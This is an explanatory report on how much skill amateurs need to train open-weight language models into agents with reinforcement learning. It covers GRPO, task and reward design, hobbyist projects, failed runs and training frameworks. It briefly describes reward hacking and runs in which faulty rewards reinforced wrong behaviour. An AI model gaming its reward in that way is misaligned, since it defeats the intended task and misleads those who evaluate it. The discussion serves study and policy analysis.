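# The Skill Needed for Amateurs to Train AI Agents with Reinforcement Learning

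## What does training an agent by reinforcement learning involve, and which skills does it call for?

In reinforcement learning, a system attempts a task, receives a score and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. To build a large language model, developers first train it to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a vast body of text. They then usually apply supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example transcripts. Reinforcement learning comes after that, often on tasks whose results a program can check, such as a calculation with a known answer or code that has to pass tests. Training on tasks that require the model to run commands, search or edit files over many steps makes it a better agent, meaning a model that pursues a task by calling tools and reacting to what they return.

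According to *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026), the leading companies' big reinforcement learning runs use more than 10,000 graphics processors (GPUs) for weeks at a time. Since 2025, individuals have been able to attempt much smaller versions. They usually start from one of Alibaba's Qwen models, which are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and modify their trained parameters. Free software runs the training loop, and low-rank adaptation (LoRA) saves memory by freezing the model and training small added matrices. Hosted services rent out the hardware, and AI coding assistants write code. It is uncertain how much skill the work still takes.

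"Amateur" here means an individual or a team of up to about five people with no laboratory infrastructure and no specialist in post-training, the work done on a model after next-token prediction. A good software engineer who has never trained a model this way counts as an amateur. Success means a real gain over the starting model (the model as it was before the training under discussion) on tasks that the training did not include. The tasks must be new because a model can improve on its practice tasks alone, and success is measured as a gain because a downloaded model may score well before anyone has trained it further. Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Tmax*, trained a Qwen model with nine billion parameters to work at the command line and raised its score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a separate set of command-line tasks, from 20.5% to 29.6%, a gain of about nine points.

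The skill needed to train an agent matters particularly for a government policy that would allow the release of open-weight models that behave as simple tools, answering a question or completing a passage, but forbid the release of agents. Such a policy assumes that people won't turn the released tools into agents. It would only delay the spread of agents if any five competent people could do this with rented hardware, but it would be much more effective if only a few specialist groups could.

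### One training step

A training run repeats one short loop, typically a few hundred times. The Tmax runs took 500 steps.

Each training step starts with choosing tasks. Each task needs an environment, which consists of the instructions, files, tools and checks that the agent works with. Ivison and colleagues drew eight tasks per step from a pool of 13,565 that they had generated with another language model.

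The model then attempts every task several times. A rollout is one complete attempt, including its tool calls and their results. A language model picks each token at random, according to probabilities it has computed, so two rollouts of the same task can take different routes, and the method depends on that variation. A Tmax step used 32 rollouts per task and at least 256 in total, each with up to 64 tool calls. Software called the harness carries out the model's tool calls and returns the results. The commands run in a sandbox, an isolated container that keeps them away from the rest of the machine.

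A verifier scores each rollout. It may be a program, such as a set of tests, or another language model acting as judge. The score is the reward, which in the simplest case is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The training software uses the rewards to compute each rollout's advantage, which is how much better or worse it scored than the other attempts at the same task.

The software then adjusts the model's weights (its parameters) to make tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and tokens in rollouts with a negative advantage less likely. Researchers call the model the policy because they treat it as a rule for choosing the next token or action. Each update must change the policy only slightly. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the most widely used algorithm, uses a clipping rule to remove the incentive to move a token's probability far at once, and a penalty to keep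 the policy close to a reference copy of itself.

Finally, the new weights go back to the generator. This phase is needed because two programs usually share the work, one built to produce text quickly and one built to compute updates, and each holds its own copy of the model. If the generator's copy is out of date, the next rollouts come from a slightly older model than the one being trained. Researchers call such data off-policy, and it can distort the update.

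Generation takes most of the time. Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing* (2026), a survey of 16 open-source training libraries, estimates generation times for a step with 512 rollouts on a single high-end GPU. A model with seven billion parameters writing 2,000 tokens per rollout needs about three minutes, while one with 32 billion parameters writing 32,000 tokens needs 3.7 hours. Generation and training can take turns on the same GPUs, which is simple and cheap, or run at the same time on separate ones, which is faster but needs more hardware and makes the rollouts staler. Ivison and colleagues ran them separately and used three quarters of their machines for generation.

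### How an agent differs from a model that answers once

The loop above also fits a model that reads a maths problem and writes one answer. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes this older case as a decision problem with a single step, in which the episode starts with a prompt and ends with the response. An agent's episode has many steps, and the agent sees only part of the situation at each one. Its actions change the situation, and their outcomes can be uncertain.

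In practice, the rollout becomes an exchange between the model and the environment. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Ammanabrolu, 2025) describes this exchange for text adventure games, household tasks and software repair. The model receives a description of the current state and writes a command. The environment executes the command, returns the new state and signals whether the episode is over. Both sides of the exchange go into one transcript, so the training software must mask out the environment's text and update the model only on tokens it wrote. A faulty mask would train the model to predict what its tools return.

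The number of turns also matters. In the software-repair experiments, a Qwen model limited to ten tool calls stayed at 3% after training, while one with 40 calls and a longer context rose from 4% to 22%. The test set had only 25 tasks, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but the lack of improvement at ten calls makes sense because an agent that runs out of turns before finishing has no successes to learn from.

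Long episodes also make it harder to tell which steps helped. The usual algorithm gives a single advantage to the whole rollout, so a needless detour in a successful attempt is reinforced as much as the decisive step. A developer's study notes, *GRPO without the maths* (2026), point out that this makes the method less suitable for long tasks, and quote the Chinese company Z.ai on its GLM-5.2 model. For very long tasks, Z.ai returned to an older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains a second model, the critic, to estimate how well an attempt is going at each point. The critic gives finer guidance, but it is another large model to train and keep in memory.

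### The advantage, worked through

That older approach is what *DeepSeekMath* set out to simplify. Its replacement, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), does without the critic and uses the other rollouts of the same task as the standard of comparison:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If two of eight rollouts of a task succeed, the rewards are two ones and six zeros, so the group mean is 0.25. The standard deviation is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.433. Each success has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each failure has an advantage of (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero. Some implementations use the sample standard deviation, which divides by seven instead of eight, and get +1.62 and −0.54.

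The formula gives the rarer outcome more weight. If only one of the eight rollouts had succeeded, its advantage would have been +2.65, against −0.38 for each failure. This weighting is useful because a rare success on a hard task is the most informative rollout in the batch, but it is also risky, since that success may have been lucky or clumsy and there is no second one to average it against. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) formally derives that the update's signal-to-noise ratio rises with the number of successes in the group.

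### Why the starting model must sometimes succeed

If all eight rollouts fail, or all eight succeed, every reward equals the group mean and every advantage is zero. The group then doesn't change the model, though it used as much computing time as any other.

If the model succeeds at a task with probability *p* and each group has *G* rollouts, all the rollouts in a group fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*G* and all succeed with probability *p*^*G*. The group therefore provides no signal with probability (1 − *p*)^*G* + *p*^*G*.

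| Success rate on the task | No signal, groups of 8 | No signal, groups of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 97% |
| 2% | 85% | 52% |
| 10% | 43% | 3% |
| 20% | 17% | under 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.8% | under 0.1% |

A task the model solves 98% of the time is as uninformative as one it solves 2% of the time.

Large groups help less than the table suggests. They make it less likely that any one task is wasted, but they cover fewer tasks. Suppose each step uses 256 rollouts on tasks with a 2% success rate. The model should succeed about five times however the rollouts are divided. With 32 groups of eight, an average of 4.8 groups will carry a signal, compared with about 3.8 with eight groups of 32.

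The waste is substantial even on ordinary training sets. Koyluoglu (2026), in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, ran a small Qwen model eight times on each of 37,970 maths problems before any training. On 51.4% of the problems, its answers were either all wrong or all right. The problem also persists as training continues. In a run that *EP-GRPO* (2026) analyses, the share of steps with no variation in reward rose from 53.6% in the early stage to 61.8% in the late stage. This is probably partly because the model improves, since *DAPO* (2025) found that the number of problems its model always solved kept increasing during training.

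*DAPO* discards the uninformative groups and generates more until the batch is full. Each update then has a full batch of informative groups, but the discarded rollouts still cost money. To reach the same accuracy in Koyluoglu's comparison, it needed 2.1 times as many rollouts as a method that predicts which problems will give mixed results, a large difference for someone renting GPUs by the hour.

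None of these methods helps with a task the model never solves. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) tested several proposed remedies on a graph-search puzzle, including denser rewards and incentives for varied answers. All failed when the starting model never produced a correct answer. Adding easier puzzles to the training set, without changing the algorithm, eventually enabled the model to solve the hard ones.

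A model may be able to solve a task even if it fails all eight attempts in a group. At a true success rate of 5%, about two thirds of groups of eight contain no success. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) calculates that such a model would almost certainly solve the task at least once in 256 attempts. But occasional success does not guarantee that the model will learn the task. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) identifies problems on which the model produces correct rollouts during training but still ends with a success rate below 10%.

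Supervised fine-tuning is the other way to get a model's success rate above zero. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained agents on TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which the agent must search for flights, hotels and restaurants and plan a trip that meets every constraint. Their three starting models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, succeeded on 0%, 0% and 0.1% of the test tasks. They fine-tuned these models on 1,198 successful transcripts from a much larger open-weight model, which raised the success rates to between 7% and 20%. Reinforcement learning then raised them to 35%, 50% and 63%.

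This is closer than Tmax to the case that worries regulators, because the starting models could not do the task at all. Ivison and colleagues skipped the fine-tuning stage for recent Qwen models, which could already complete some terminal tasks. Someone starting from a model that had never acted as an agent would probably have to find a capable teacher, collect its transcripts and keep only the successful ones, as Wu and colleagues did. That is a real obstacle, but ordinary methods can overcome it as long as capable teachers remain available.

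### Five skills

Training an agent by reinforcement learning calls for five kinds of skill: designing tasks and rewards, choosing algorithms and settings, running distributed systems, diagnosing failed runs, and evaluating results. This division reflects how practitioners encounter the problems. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a book about training with one or a few GPUs, has separate parts on reward design, stability, the rollout engine and hardware, a catalogue of failures, and evaluation.

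Whether a model can learn from training depends on the tasks and rewards. The tasks have to be ones the model sometimes succeeds at, and the verifier has to reward the intended work, since training will also reinforce any way of scoring well without doing it (reward hacking). Wu and colleagues compared different selections of tasks, keeping the model, the number of tasks and the reward the same. Training only on hard tasks gave a success rate of 25.9%, while a mixture of easy, medium and hard ones gave 49.9%. They also compared rewards. For the largest model, a detailed reward with points for partial progress produced the best travel planner, but the model's score on question-answering tasks from outside the training fell to 36.7%, from 41.9% before reinforcement learning. With a coarser reward, the model avoided this loss but scored four points lower at travel planning. An amateur who tested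 only on travel plans would have picked the detailed reward without noticing the decline in question answering.

Choosing algorithms and settings means picking among the many published variants of GRPO and setting the group size, the size of each update (the learning rate) and the clipping limits. The evidence suggests that a sensible default works fairly well. On TravelPlanner, plain GRPO trailed two more elaborate algorithms by about seven points with the smallest model and beat both by about four with the largest. These gaps are small compared with the 24-point difference made by the choice of tasks. A beginner who copies settings can still go wrong, because the settings interact. Koyluoglu found that the two ways of selecting problems in his study worked best with different learning rates and opposite batch shapes, and he needed 168 training runs to compare them fairly. Few amateurs can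 afford such a search, so they depend on someone else having done it for a similar model and task.

Systems work begins when the training loop no longer fits in a single program. In Prime Intellect's *prime rl*, an open framework for agent training, a run consists of three cooperating processes, including one that serves the current model and another that conducts the rollouts, computes the advantages and packs the results into batches. These processes also depend on sandboxes, which must reliably start, run untrusted commands and return the results. When Wu and colleagues made tools fail at random during training, their agent coped with failure rates of up to 5%, but at 10% it learned more slowly and ended up clearly worse. Lambert describes reinforcement learning at the frontier as "mostly an engineering, stability, and throughput problem". An amateur has fewer machines to manage but must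 do all the engineering themselves.

Diagnosis is hard because a broken run often looks normal and one symptom can have several causes. A reward stuck at zero may mean that the tasks are too difficult, or that the code for extracting the model's answer is faulty and marks correct answers wrong. More computing time fixes neither problem. Some runs collapse and never recover their performance. Others get worse while the main chart improves. Verma reports a run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps as accuracy fell. Some of a software engineer's habits carry over, such as reading the transcripts and distrusting a perfect score. Knowing which quantity to inspect first is harder to learn from other work, and much of Verma's book lists what to check first for each symptom.

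Evaluation shows whether the other four improved the model. The main difficulty is noise. If a model solves about half of its test tasks, a test of 36 tasks has a standard error of roughly eight percentage points, which is enough to hide most of the gains in this field or produce false ones of the same size. With 500 tasks, the error falls to about two points. Verma ranked several models on 36 samples and saw the order change when the test grew to 500. Ivison and colleagues ran each evaluation three times, searched their training tasks for text that overlapped with the benchmark, and used scores on a different benchmark to choose which saved version of the model to report. They also noticed that the sandbox provider affected the scores, because a faster one installed software sooner and caused fewer timeouts. A developer who tested the starting model on one provider and the trained model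 on another could therefore measure a gain that came from the sandbox.

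## What have hobbyists and single developers actually trained?

Since early 2025, individuals have trained small open-weight models to use a calculator, search a document, find functions in a code base and sort lists. Where the cost is known, each project cost less than $100. Gains on broad public tests of agents are much rarer. The clearest one by a single developer came from Dan Austin, who raised a Qwen model's score on a command-line benchmark from 7% to 18.25%. He had free use of 32 data-centre GPUs and help from the people who wrote his training software.

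### The first reproductions

The earliest projects copied a result by the Chinese company DeepSeek. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before answering. It also released R1-Zero, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning without supervised fine-tuning. If this method also worked at small scale, anyone with a base model (one that has only learned to predict the next token) and a puzzle with checkable answers could try it.

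Within days, Pan, Zhang, Wang and colleagues tried it in *TinyZero* (2025) on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Their Qwen2.5 model with three billion parameters learned to search through combinations and check its own answers, for less than $30. A model with half a billion parameters did not learn to reason. The code adapts veRL, an existing training framework, and anyone with two suitable GPUs can repeat the run with a few commands. Pan and colleagues were university researchers, so their project is better evidence about price than about skill. The price has kept falling. In *PocketRL* (2026), Du trained a model with seven billion parameters on one gaming card for $4.71.

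*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Small LLMs* (2025) describes a similarly limited run, which had to finish within 24 hours on four mid-range data-centre GPUs with only enough memory for six sampled answers per step. The run started from a small model that DeepSeek had already taught to reason by fine-tuning it on R1's output.

Many early reproductions took the same shortcut, which makes their final scores hard to interpret. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) collects scores on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. A seven-billion-parameter model from the company Skywork reached 69.8% after starting from one of DeepSeek's ready-made reasoning models. Oat-Zero, a model of the same size, reached 43.3% after starting from Qwen2.5-Math. Much of that gap probably existed before either team began reinforcement learning, and the lower-scoring model may well have gained more from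 the training.

These models solved puzzles and maths problems in a single answer. None of them used tools.

### One developer, from a calculator to a trainer of agents

Dan Austin, who publishes as Danau5tin, has documented in unusual detail how he learned to train agents. By July 2026, his public profile described him as a principal software engineer at Microsoft, according to *AI Trains AI* (2026), an analysis of his latest project.

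*Calculator Agent Training with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* describes a developer's small first project, in which he taught two Qwen2.5 models to use a calculator that accepted only nested instructions in a fixed format. On his own test questions, the three-billion-parameter model's score rose from 27% to 89%, and the half-billion-parameter model's rose from 0.6% to 34%. Several of the problems he had to fix were ordinary software faults: GPUs that hung until he changed a communication setting, misplaced quotation marks in the framework's code, and an access key that did not reach every process.

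Austin later gave the same test to models he had not trained from Qwen3, which was released seven months after Qwen2.5. The four-billion-parameter version scored 82.3%. His training had worked, but this slightly larger free model scored almost as high as the one he had trained.

In July 2025 Austin turned to command-line work with *Terminal-Bench-RL*, a training system that runs every rollout in its own container. He built it on rLLM, a framework from Berkeley, after finding serious bugs in others. He used Anthropic's Claude models to generate and check 331 training tasks, and he says Claude Opus 4 helped him a great deal in debugging the GPU clusters. The code ran stably on setups from two GPUs to 32 H100s, which are Nvidia data-centre chips. But he estimated that a full run with Qwen3-32B would need £30,000 to £50,000 of computing time, and he told readers of Hacker News, a forum for programmers,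 that he could afford only testing. LoRA would have cut the bill, but rLLM did not yet support it, and he had already moved his code between frameworks twice.

The announcement nevertheless featured his agent's score of 13.75% on the original version of Terminal-Bench, which put the agent in 19th place on the leaderboard, ahead of a Stanford agent that used a Qwen3 model seven times as large. His agent used the ordinary Qwen3-32B, with no further training. Austin had written a better prompt and better tools, and he said so. Some readers still mistook the score for a training result until another commenter pointed out that the project had none. This mistake is easy to make with any agent, because a good harness can raise a score as much as training can. A gain is evidence that training worked only if the starting model was tested with the same prompt and tools.

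Later in 2025, Austin got the result he wanted with Orca-Agent, a Qwen3-14B model he trained as an orchestrator. It divides up a task and gives the parts to helper agents, some of which explore the files while others write code. He trained it on 32 H100s supplied by a sponsor, Tara, with up to 256 containers running at once. The model's score on TerminalBench rose from 7% to 18.25%, close to the 19.7% of Qwen3-Coder-480B, a far larger model. Austin does not name the benchmark's version, so these scores can't be reliably compared with the Tmax scores on version 2.1. The gain counts as a success because he trained the model on synthetic tasks and tested it on the public benchmark.

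His methods had changed since July. In the earlier design, 35% of the reward came from a language model that judged how the agent worked, for example whether it planned ahead and kept a to-do list. Orca-Agent earned its reward only by passing unit tests, because every "smart" reward he tried led to collapse. He also selected tasks by difficulty. The first stage used 41 tasks that the starting model had solved once or twice in three attempts, and the second used tasks that the partly trained model solved one to four times in five attempts. This avoids most groups that provide no training signal.

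Austin also had expert help. He thanks the team behind Prime Intellect's prime-rl for "dealing with my endless questions" and credits a conversation with the researcher Alex Dimakis for the idea of training the orchestrator. An ordinary hobbyist could copy the reward and task selection from his published code, but would struggle to get the hardware or that kind of advice.

*ai-trains-ai*, which Austin published in July 2026, is an attempt to train an agent that trains other models. Given a description of a skill, the agent writes the environment, data, reward and settings for a complete training job. The system then trains a small Qwen3 model on that job and tests it on hidden questions, and the result counts toward the agent's reward. Claude Fable 5 wrote all the code, and Austin trained the agent, a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 model, with LoRA through Tinker, a hosted training service.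 According to his model card, the system ran about 1,750 of these small training jobs, all on rented GPUs.

The agent first learned to submit jobs that ran. The small models improved only later, *AI Trains AI* reports, from close to zero on the hidden questions to between 0.22 and 0.48. Part of what the agent learned was simply to choose the larger of two available starting models, which it did 95% of the time, up from 42%. Austin also held back one family of tasks, on sorting out technical incidents. The agent's mean reward on those tasks rose from 0.399 to 0.545 by step 34, then slipped to 0.492 by step 54. There were only ten attempts at each stage, so the improvement is suggestive at best.

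In an earlier version of the experiment, the code that detected tool use looked for a tool's name in the wrong place, so the model never received a component worth 0.4 of the reward. The reward curve rose anyway, so the bug wasn't obvious. Austin threw away the trained checkpoints, redesigned the tasks and started again.

### Narrow agents on one or two GPUs

Most individual projects train agents for simpler tasks than using the command line. *Llama-8B Teaches Itself Baby Steps to Deep Research Using RL* (diegocaples, March 2025) describes training a model to search the Apollo 13 mission report. The developer modified existing GRPO code to let the model call a search tool. The model, Meta's eight-billion-parameter Llama, wrote the questions, searched for the answers and graded its own work. Its accuracy on questions about the report rose from 23% to 53% in under an hour. The project's page,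 *AutoDidact*, gives 59% on 68 validation questions.

Before training, the model often garbled its search requests, or made up search results and replied to them. diegocaples thinks it mostly learned to stop making these basic mistakes, and found that progress slowed once it had. Correcting such mistakes may be the easiest improvement for an amateur to make, because the model already has the underlying ability.

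tsnewnami, in *Training an Agent with Reinforcement Learning*, started from a problem at work. The developer evaluated customer-support agents for a software company and noticed that none of them could search a GitHub repository. Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters scored below 20% on questions about code that tsnewnami had generated, while the 32-billion-parameter version scored 50%. The developer chose the largest because it succeeded often enough to learn. OpenPipe, the company behind the ART training framework, had published settings for an email agent, and tsnewnami reused them.

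Much of the work went into the questions. When they were too general, the agent answered from memory without searching. When they named the relevant functions, the agent repeated the names and the language model judge marked the answer correct. By step 264, the agent answered an average of 86% of the questions in a training batch correctly. The 50% score from before training came from a separate benchmark, so comparing the two figures does not show how much the agent improved on unseen questions.

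Ready-made environments remove some of this labour. *Exploring Environments Hub* (2025) is a walkthrough of Prime Intellect's public collection by a developer who publishes as anakin87. The developer chose version 0.1.5 of alphabet-sort, in which a model must keep a list of names in order as more arrive, and trained Qwen3-0.6B on it. Most settings were the library's defaults, but the developer found the batch sizes by trial and error. Qwen3's standard formatting deletes earlier reasoning from the conversation, which breaks this kind of training. This would have been hard for a beginner to spot, but the library's documentation pointed to a corrected copy of the model.

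The mean reward rose from 0.403 to 0.578 on five examples with three attempts each. Because the scores varied widely, the developer repeated the test on a larger sample, which confirmed the improvement. Few hobby projects include this second check.

In *Training a 4B model to produce 81% faster query plans than Postgres*, Bansal (2026) trained a Qwen model to propose query plans for Postgres, a widely used database. A query plan sets how the database combines tables to answer a query. The reward can be measured directly because it depends on how long the database takes with the model's plan and with its own default plan. In one example, the default plan takes 118 milliseconds. A plan that takes 74 earns +0.47, and one that takes 163 earns −0.32. These values match the natural logarithm of the default time divided by the new time, so the reward for halving the time is as large as the penalty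 for doubling it. The 81% in the title compares the trained model with Postgres, so it does not show how much the training improved Qwen.

In November 2026, specialists Ben Burtenshaw and Kashif Rasul published the newest recipe for non-specialists, Hugging Face's *Swarms, Flocks, Gangs* (2026). In it, four agents share one Qwen3-0.6B model, and each sees only its own part of a set of whole numbers. The team succeeds when one agent submits the full set in order, and the team loses some reward for every token it writes. According to oaoage's *TRL* (2026), a summary in Japanese, the success rate rose from an average of 6.6% over the first five updates to 82.3% over the last five of 75. The trained team solved 26 of 32 problems (81%) not used in training. An untrained team that took the best of eight attempts solved 37.5% and used about 13 times as many tokens.

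Someone who repeats the exercise may get a lower score. After 50 updates, a separate run with TRL, Hugging Face's training library, reached 60.9% on problems not used in training.

| Project | Model trained | Hardware | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| *TinyZero* | Qwen2.5, 3B | 2 A100s | under $30 |
| Austin's calculator agent | Qwen2.5, 3B | 4 A100s, 3 hours | $23.51 |
| *AutoDidact* | Llama, 8B | 1 RTX 4090, 1 hour | not reported |
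| tsnewnami's code-search agent | Qwen2.5, 32B | 1 H100, 2 days | about $90 |
| alphabet-sort | Qwen3, 0.6B | 2 A6000s, 8 hours | not reported |
| Hugging Face's four agents | Qwen3, 0.6B | 2 H200s, 5 hours | about $50 |
| Orca-Agent | Qwen3, 14B | 32 H100s | paid by a sponsor |

Each inexpensive run taught a model one skill, and the developer tested it on tasks of the same kind. Orca-Agent, however, had to handle many kinds of command-line work. At the rate tsnewnami paid, 32 H100s would cost about $60 an hour, or more than $1,400 a day, not counting failed attempts.

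### Failed runs and survivorship bias

Basha (2026), in *When my RL agent started writing about Star Wars*, describes a failed run in detail. Basha works at Verizon on a system that finds documents for network engineers. For a hackathon in April 2026, he set out to train Qwen2.5-3B to resolve IT support tickets with seven tools. After about four hours, he discovered that the training library was not passing the tool descriptions to the model properly, so the model was choosing actions without them. He tried three workarounds, but none produced a clean rollout.

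The loss, the quantity the training software tries to reduce, had meanwhile stayed at 0.0 for half an hour. In ordinary training, a flat loss can mean the model has finished learning. But with Basha's version of GRPO, the loss fluctuates around zero even in a healthy run, so it is little help in judging progress. He found the fault by reading the model's answers, which were about the making of *Star Wars*. A reward for concise answers had one condition reversed, so it gave points to any answer over 400 characters.

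With a deadline that afternoon, Basha dropped the tools, so the model was no longer an agent. He gave it the ticket and a few candidate articles and asked for a single answer. Over 200 training steps, the model became better at citing the articles and at stating how confident it was. The score for the content of its answers, which measured overlap with a reference text, rose only from 0.16 to 0.18. These results are rewards from training on just 50 tickets, with no separate test. Basha considers the simpler model useful, and it may be.

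*Qwen3-1.7B-Swarm-Arena-RL-v1*, another failure, resembles the Hugging Face recipe. Its developer, CK0607, trained four separate adapters on one frozen model to play as a team in a simulated contest, then published the weights marked "not-admitted" because the team had not passed the project's own checks on performance and communication.

Public failures like these are unusual. O'Shei (2026) observes in *Live training streams bring public debugging to open RL* that most open models are released as finished weights with selected benchmark scores, while the failed attempts stay hidden. This leads to survivorship bias, the error of judging a method only by its visible successes. If ten people publish working agents, readers can't tell from those models whether only ten people tried, which would mean the method is easy, or 200 tried and 190 failed.

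Selection also happens within a project. The agent Austin released in 2026 came from a series labelled pilot 7, and his model card refers to write-ups of failed pilots. He released the version from step 34 because it did best on the held-back tasks. He discloses this, but the best of several noisy scores tends to be too high.

Hugging Face has begun to let researchers stream training runs live, which O'Shei compares to debugging software in public. Streaming would reduce the bias if people committed to it before they knew how a run would end. It would still miss people who never stream, some of whom have succeeded. Companies have commercial reasons to keep a working agent private, and anyone training one for a harmful purpose has even stronger reasons. The public record is therefore enough to prove that a kind of training is possible, but not to estimate how often it succeeds.

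### Novices or experienced engineers?

The developers whose backgrounds are known are not complete beginners. Austin became a principal engineer at a large software company. Basha and tsnewnami both worked with language-model systems in their jobs. Whoever wrote the alphabet-sort walkthrough had already trained one model with GRPO. diegocaples gives no employment history, but adding tool calls to someone else's training code takes a competent programmer.

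They were new to this kind of training, though, and their accounts show which skills they lacked. Renting a GPU, installing a framework and starting a run was irritating but stopped nobody for long. The more serious mistakes were rewards that reinforced the wrong behavior, tasks of the wrong difficulty and scores that were weaker evidence than they seemed. Their engineering habits helped once something looked suspicious. Basha read the transcripts, and anakin87 reran the test.

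Austin fit the definition of an amateur when he trained the calculator model. By the time of Orca-Agent, he had built two training systems, moved between several frameworks and run jobs on clusters of up to 32 GPUs. His best result shows what a capable engineer could do with months of practice and a sponsor's hardware, which is much more than five competent strangers would achieve on a first attempt. Whether a true novice could follow the same path is harder to judge, because most people who publish their experiments already write software.

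## How much of the work do open frameworks and community guides take over?

Austin, tsnewnami and Basha all built on a training loop from a framework, a software library that generates rollouts, computes advantages, spreads each update over the available GPUs, sends the new weights back to the generator and logs the results. Frameworks now do most of the systems work in agent training, and their default settings replace much of the knowledge of algorithms that users would otherwise need. Users still have to design tasks and rewards, work out why a run has failed and test the trained model, and the three developers made their most serious mistakes in these areas.

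In 2025 people still often complained about the infrastructure that training required. Will Brown, who wrote the verifiers library for building environments, argued in a talk published by AI Engineer that developers needed too much of it to turn a working agent into a model they could train. His example was verl, the framework that *TinyZero* adapted. Infrastructure is now much less of an obstacle. In July 2025, Austin had to build his own system for running each rollout in a container. Seven months later, SkyRL, a framework from Berkeley, added support for Harbor, which runs agents in sandboxes and checks their work. A developer with a set of checkable command-line tasks could then start training with a single launch script.

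### From ten lines to a full agent run

The quick-start example in Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, part of the documentation for its TRL library, is ten lines long. The user chooses the model, the problems and how to score the answers. The example uses a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters, a public set of maths problems and a ready-made function that checks the final answer. Training takes about a day on eight GPUs. Anyone who can install Python packages could run it without knowing what "advantage" means in reinforcement learning.

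The script can be so short because TRL supplies defaults for everything else. Its configuration has more than 170 settings, 66 of them specific to this trainer and the rest for model training in general. Many of the defaults save the user much reading. For example, TRL leaves out the original penalty for drifting from a reference model by default, because several later studies found it unnecessary. If a separate program generates the rollouts, TRL also corrects for small differences between the probabilities the two programs compute.

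Other defaults suit the example but are unsuitable for an agent or for a smaller machine. By default, TRL makes eight attempts at each problem and processes eight attempts per GPU, so on eight GPUs each update draws on eight problems. The same script would still run on one GPU, but each update would draw on only one problem. If the model solved such problems 10% of the time, all eight attempts would fail in 43% of the updates, and those updates would carry no signal.

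TRL's default length limit, which stops an answer after 256 tokens, is another pitfall. Hugging Face's *OpenEnv Integration for Training LLMs with Environments* explains that in agent training the limit covers the whole episode, including everything the tools return. One long file could use it up before the agent did anything else.

| Decision | Ten-line maths example | Agent with tools |
|---|---|---|
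| Tasks | A public dataset | Instructions, files, tools and a starting state for each task |
| Reward | A ready-made answer check | Custom code that judges the outcome |
| Length | Default | Limits on turns and on tokens for the whole episode |
| Batch | Default | Tasks per update and attempts per task |
| Generation | Default | Shared or separate GPUs, and how to divide the memory |
| Environment | None | Where it runs and how many sessions it accepts |

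Specialists disagree about some settings. *DAPO* recommends ignoring answers that hit the length limit when computing the update. Unsloth's *Advanced RL Documentation* advises against this, because when many answers are cut off, there may be nothing left to train on and the calculation can produce an invalid number. A beginner who followed *DAPO* but kept TRL's short limit could have this problem.

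Wu and colleagues' results suggest that most of the 66 settings can probably stay as they are. But a beginner can't easily tell which few need attention in their own project.

### Choosing a framework

The main frameworks differ in how much they expect the user to know already. This table lists them roughly from least to most demanding.

| Framework | Main use | What the user needs |
|---|---|---|
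| Unsloth | Training on a personal computer, with a graphical interface | Basic Python and a way to score answers |
| ART | Adding training to an existing Python application | Application programming and a score for each rollout |
| TRL | General training after next-token prediction | Python, and knowing which defaults to change |
| rLLM | Training an agent built with other tools | A working agent and an evaluator |
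| prime-rl | Training on verifiers environments, from one GPU to thousands | Command-line skills and some systems knowledge |
| SkyRL | Large or customised agent runs | Distributed systems, and sometimes changes to training code |
| verl | Training across many GPUs | Cluster administration and a good grasp of the algorithms |

This ranking largely matches a June 2026 comparison in which Turing Post recommends ART or Unsloth for accessible experiments, SkyRL for a complete set of tools, and an extension of verl for large-scale training.

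*Agent Reinforcement Trainer* (ART) shows how the easier frameworks divide the work. The developer's program runs the agent, perhaps on a laptop, and assigns a reward to each finished rollout. A server with a GPU does the rest, pausing generation during each update. The project also publishes worked examples, including the email agent whose settings tsnewnami reused.

prime-rl expects more of the user but takes over some decisions as well as the machinery. Prime Intellect includes difficulty filtering in the default configuration, which automates part of the task selection that Austin did in stages for Orca-Agent. Its installation script needs only one command and one suitable Nvidia GPU. The user still has to supply tasks that the model can sometimes solve.

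The choice of framework probably matters less than you would expect from how often beginners ask about it. *The Ultimate Guide to RL Environments* (Hugging Face, 2026) describes building the same environments in six environment frameworks, including verifiers and SkyRL's own. All six could express them, and they differed mainly in convenience. A poor choice still wastes time, as Austin found. Griggs, Moritz and Tang (2026) estimate that porting a published training method takes days or weeks.

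Griggs and colleagues address this problem with a common set of training commands. SkyRL now runs scripts written for Tinker, the hosted service Austin used in 2026, on the user's own GPUs. A developer can therefore start on rented infrastructure and leave it without rewriting the training script.

### Connecting an agent that already works

Many amateurs already have an agent that sends text to a language model through an ordinary programming interface and gets text back. Training also requires the exact tokens the model generated and the probability it assigned to each one. These can't be recovered reliably from the text alone, because the same words can be split into tokens in different ways.

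rLLM solves this with a gateway, a program that sits between the agent and the model and records the tokens and probabilities as they pass. The developer adds a one-line marker to the function that runs the agent, points its model calls at the gateway and writes a second function to score the result. The published example needs about 35 lines for the agent, the evaluator and the training script together. rLLM also works with more than ten existing command-line harnesses, including Claude Code and Codex.

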